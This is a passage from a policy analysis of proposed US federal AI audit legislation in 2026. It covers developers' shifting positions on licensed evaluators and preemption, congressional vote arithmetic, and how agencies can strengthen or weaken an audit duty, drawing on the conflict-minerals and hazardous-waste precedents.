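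Anthropic's draft is a company proposal, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that the company would revise it. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and would consider an audit duty far too little.

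The November elections gave Democrats less reason to give up state laws in exchange for an audit duty. From January, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they will no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill through the House. But they would still need four more votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill. With every member voting, overriding him would take 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats could therefore still have to accept some form of preemption to get Trump's signature.

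### What developers support, clause by clause

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they favour mandatory outside checks, so their positions on particular clauses and the timing of their endorsements are more informative than their general support. CNBC reports that Anthropic backed California's two auditor bills in August, while legislators were still considering them. OpenAI formally endorsed them in September, on the day Newsom signed them, when its support could hardly change the outcome.

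OpenAI acted earlier on the FRONTIER Act. In September, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that he had met one of the sponsors to support the clause on licensed evaluators. OpenAI's support has some value because, according to Hashim, the bill requires outsiders to assess a company's practices as well as its models, which none of OpenAI's November agreements does. If the committee narrows that clause to models alone, OpenAI's reaction will be a good test of its support.

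Anthropic's record is longer and less consistent. In June it wanted government to authorise and inspect evaluators, in October its draft let them certify themselves, and in November Amodei wanted licences again. Its position on state law changed in the same way. The November position came after public criticism and an election that made the October terms harder to win support for, so Anthropic may have been responding to circumstances more than changing its mind. Its response to Trahan's rewrite, which includes licences and a real floor, should help show which.

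Meta has shown its preferences mainly through spending. It put $65 million into the midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a reporter's post quoted by thezvi, who interprets the spending as opposition to regulation. Meta may have withdrawn the money because it expected to lose, and the withdrawal does not commit the company to supporting anything.

### What agencies can do with an audit duty

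Legislators can't specify every test in a statute, so they leave thresholds, qualifications and methods to an agency. This suits a field where tests go out of date within months. Purser argues that a law displacing state rules must at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model, so Congress would have had to pass another law for each improvement.

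The same powers can also weaken an audit duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the thresholds that define a large developer would be reviewed at least every two years. An official could raise them, and each increase could release companies from the audit without a vote in Congress. An agency can also license only lenient evaluators, or lack the money to license any.

An earlier audit duty went largely unused, although Congress had never repealed it. In 2010 Congress required companies that use certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours to report on their sources and have the report independently audited. Four years later an appeals court struck down the part of the scheme that made companies state that products had not been found to be "conflict free". The securities regulator's staff announced in response that a company needed an audit only if it chose to call a product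 conflict free. Few did, and most reports went unaudited.

Regulators can also strengthen a duty through rule-making. The European Commission, for example, has drafted a broad reading of the AI Act's vague wording on access. American agencies have less freedom to do this, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress wants evaluators to see training records, it should name those records in the law or expressly authorize an agency to add them.

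The order of the rules also matters. OpenAI published a framework for federal legislation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for listing obligations that have to be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. For example, an auditor can't compare two companies' risk reports until somebody has decided what the reports must measure. If a statute sets a date for audits but none for those decisions, the agency may have to postpone the audits.

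Congress has dealt with slow agencies by specifying what happens if they miss a deadline. A 1984 law banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by certain dates. This gave industry a reason to want the rules on time, and the agency issued the last main set in May 1990, on the final deadline. An AI law could similarly require developers to hire an evaluator from California's registry if the Commerce Department has licensed none within a year.
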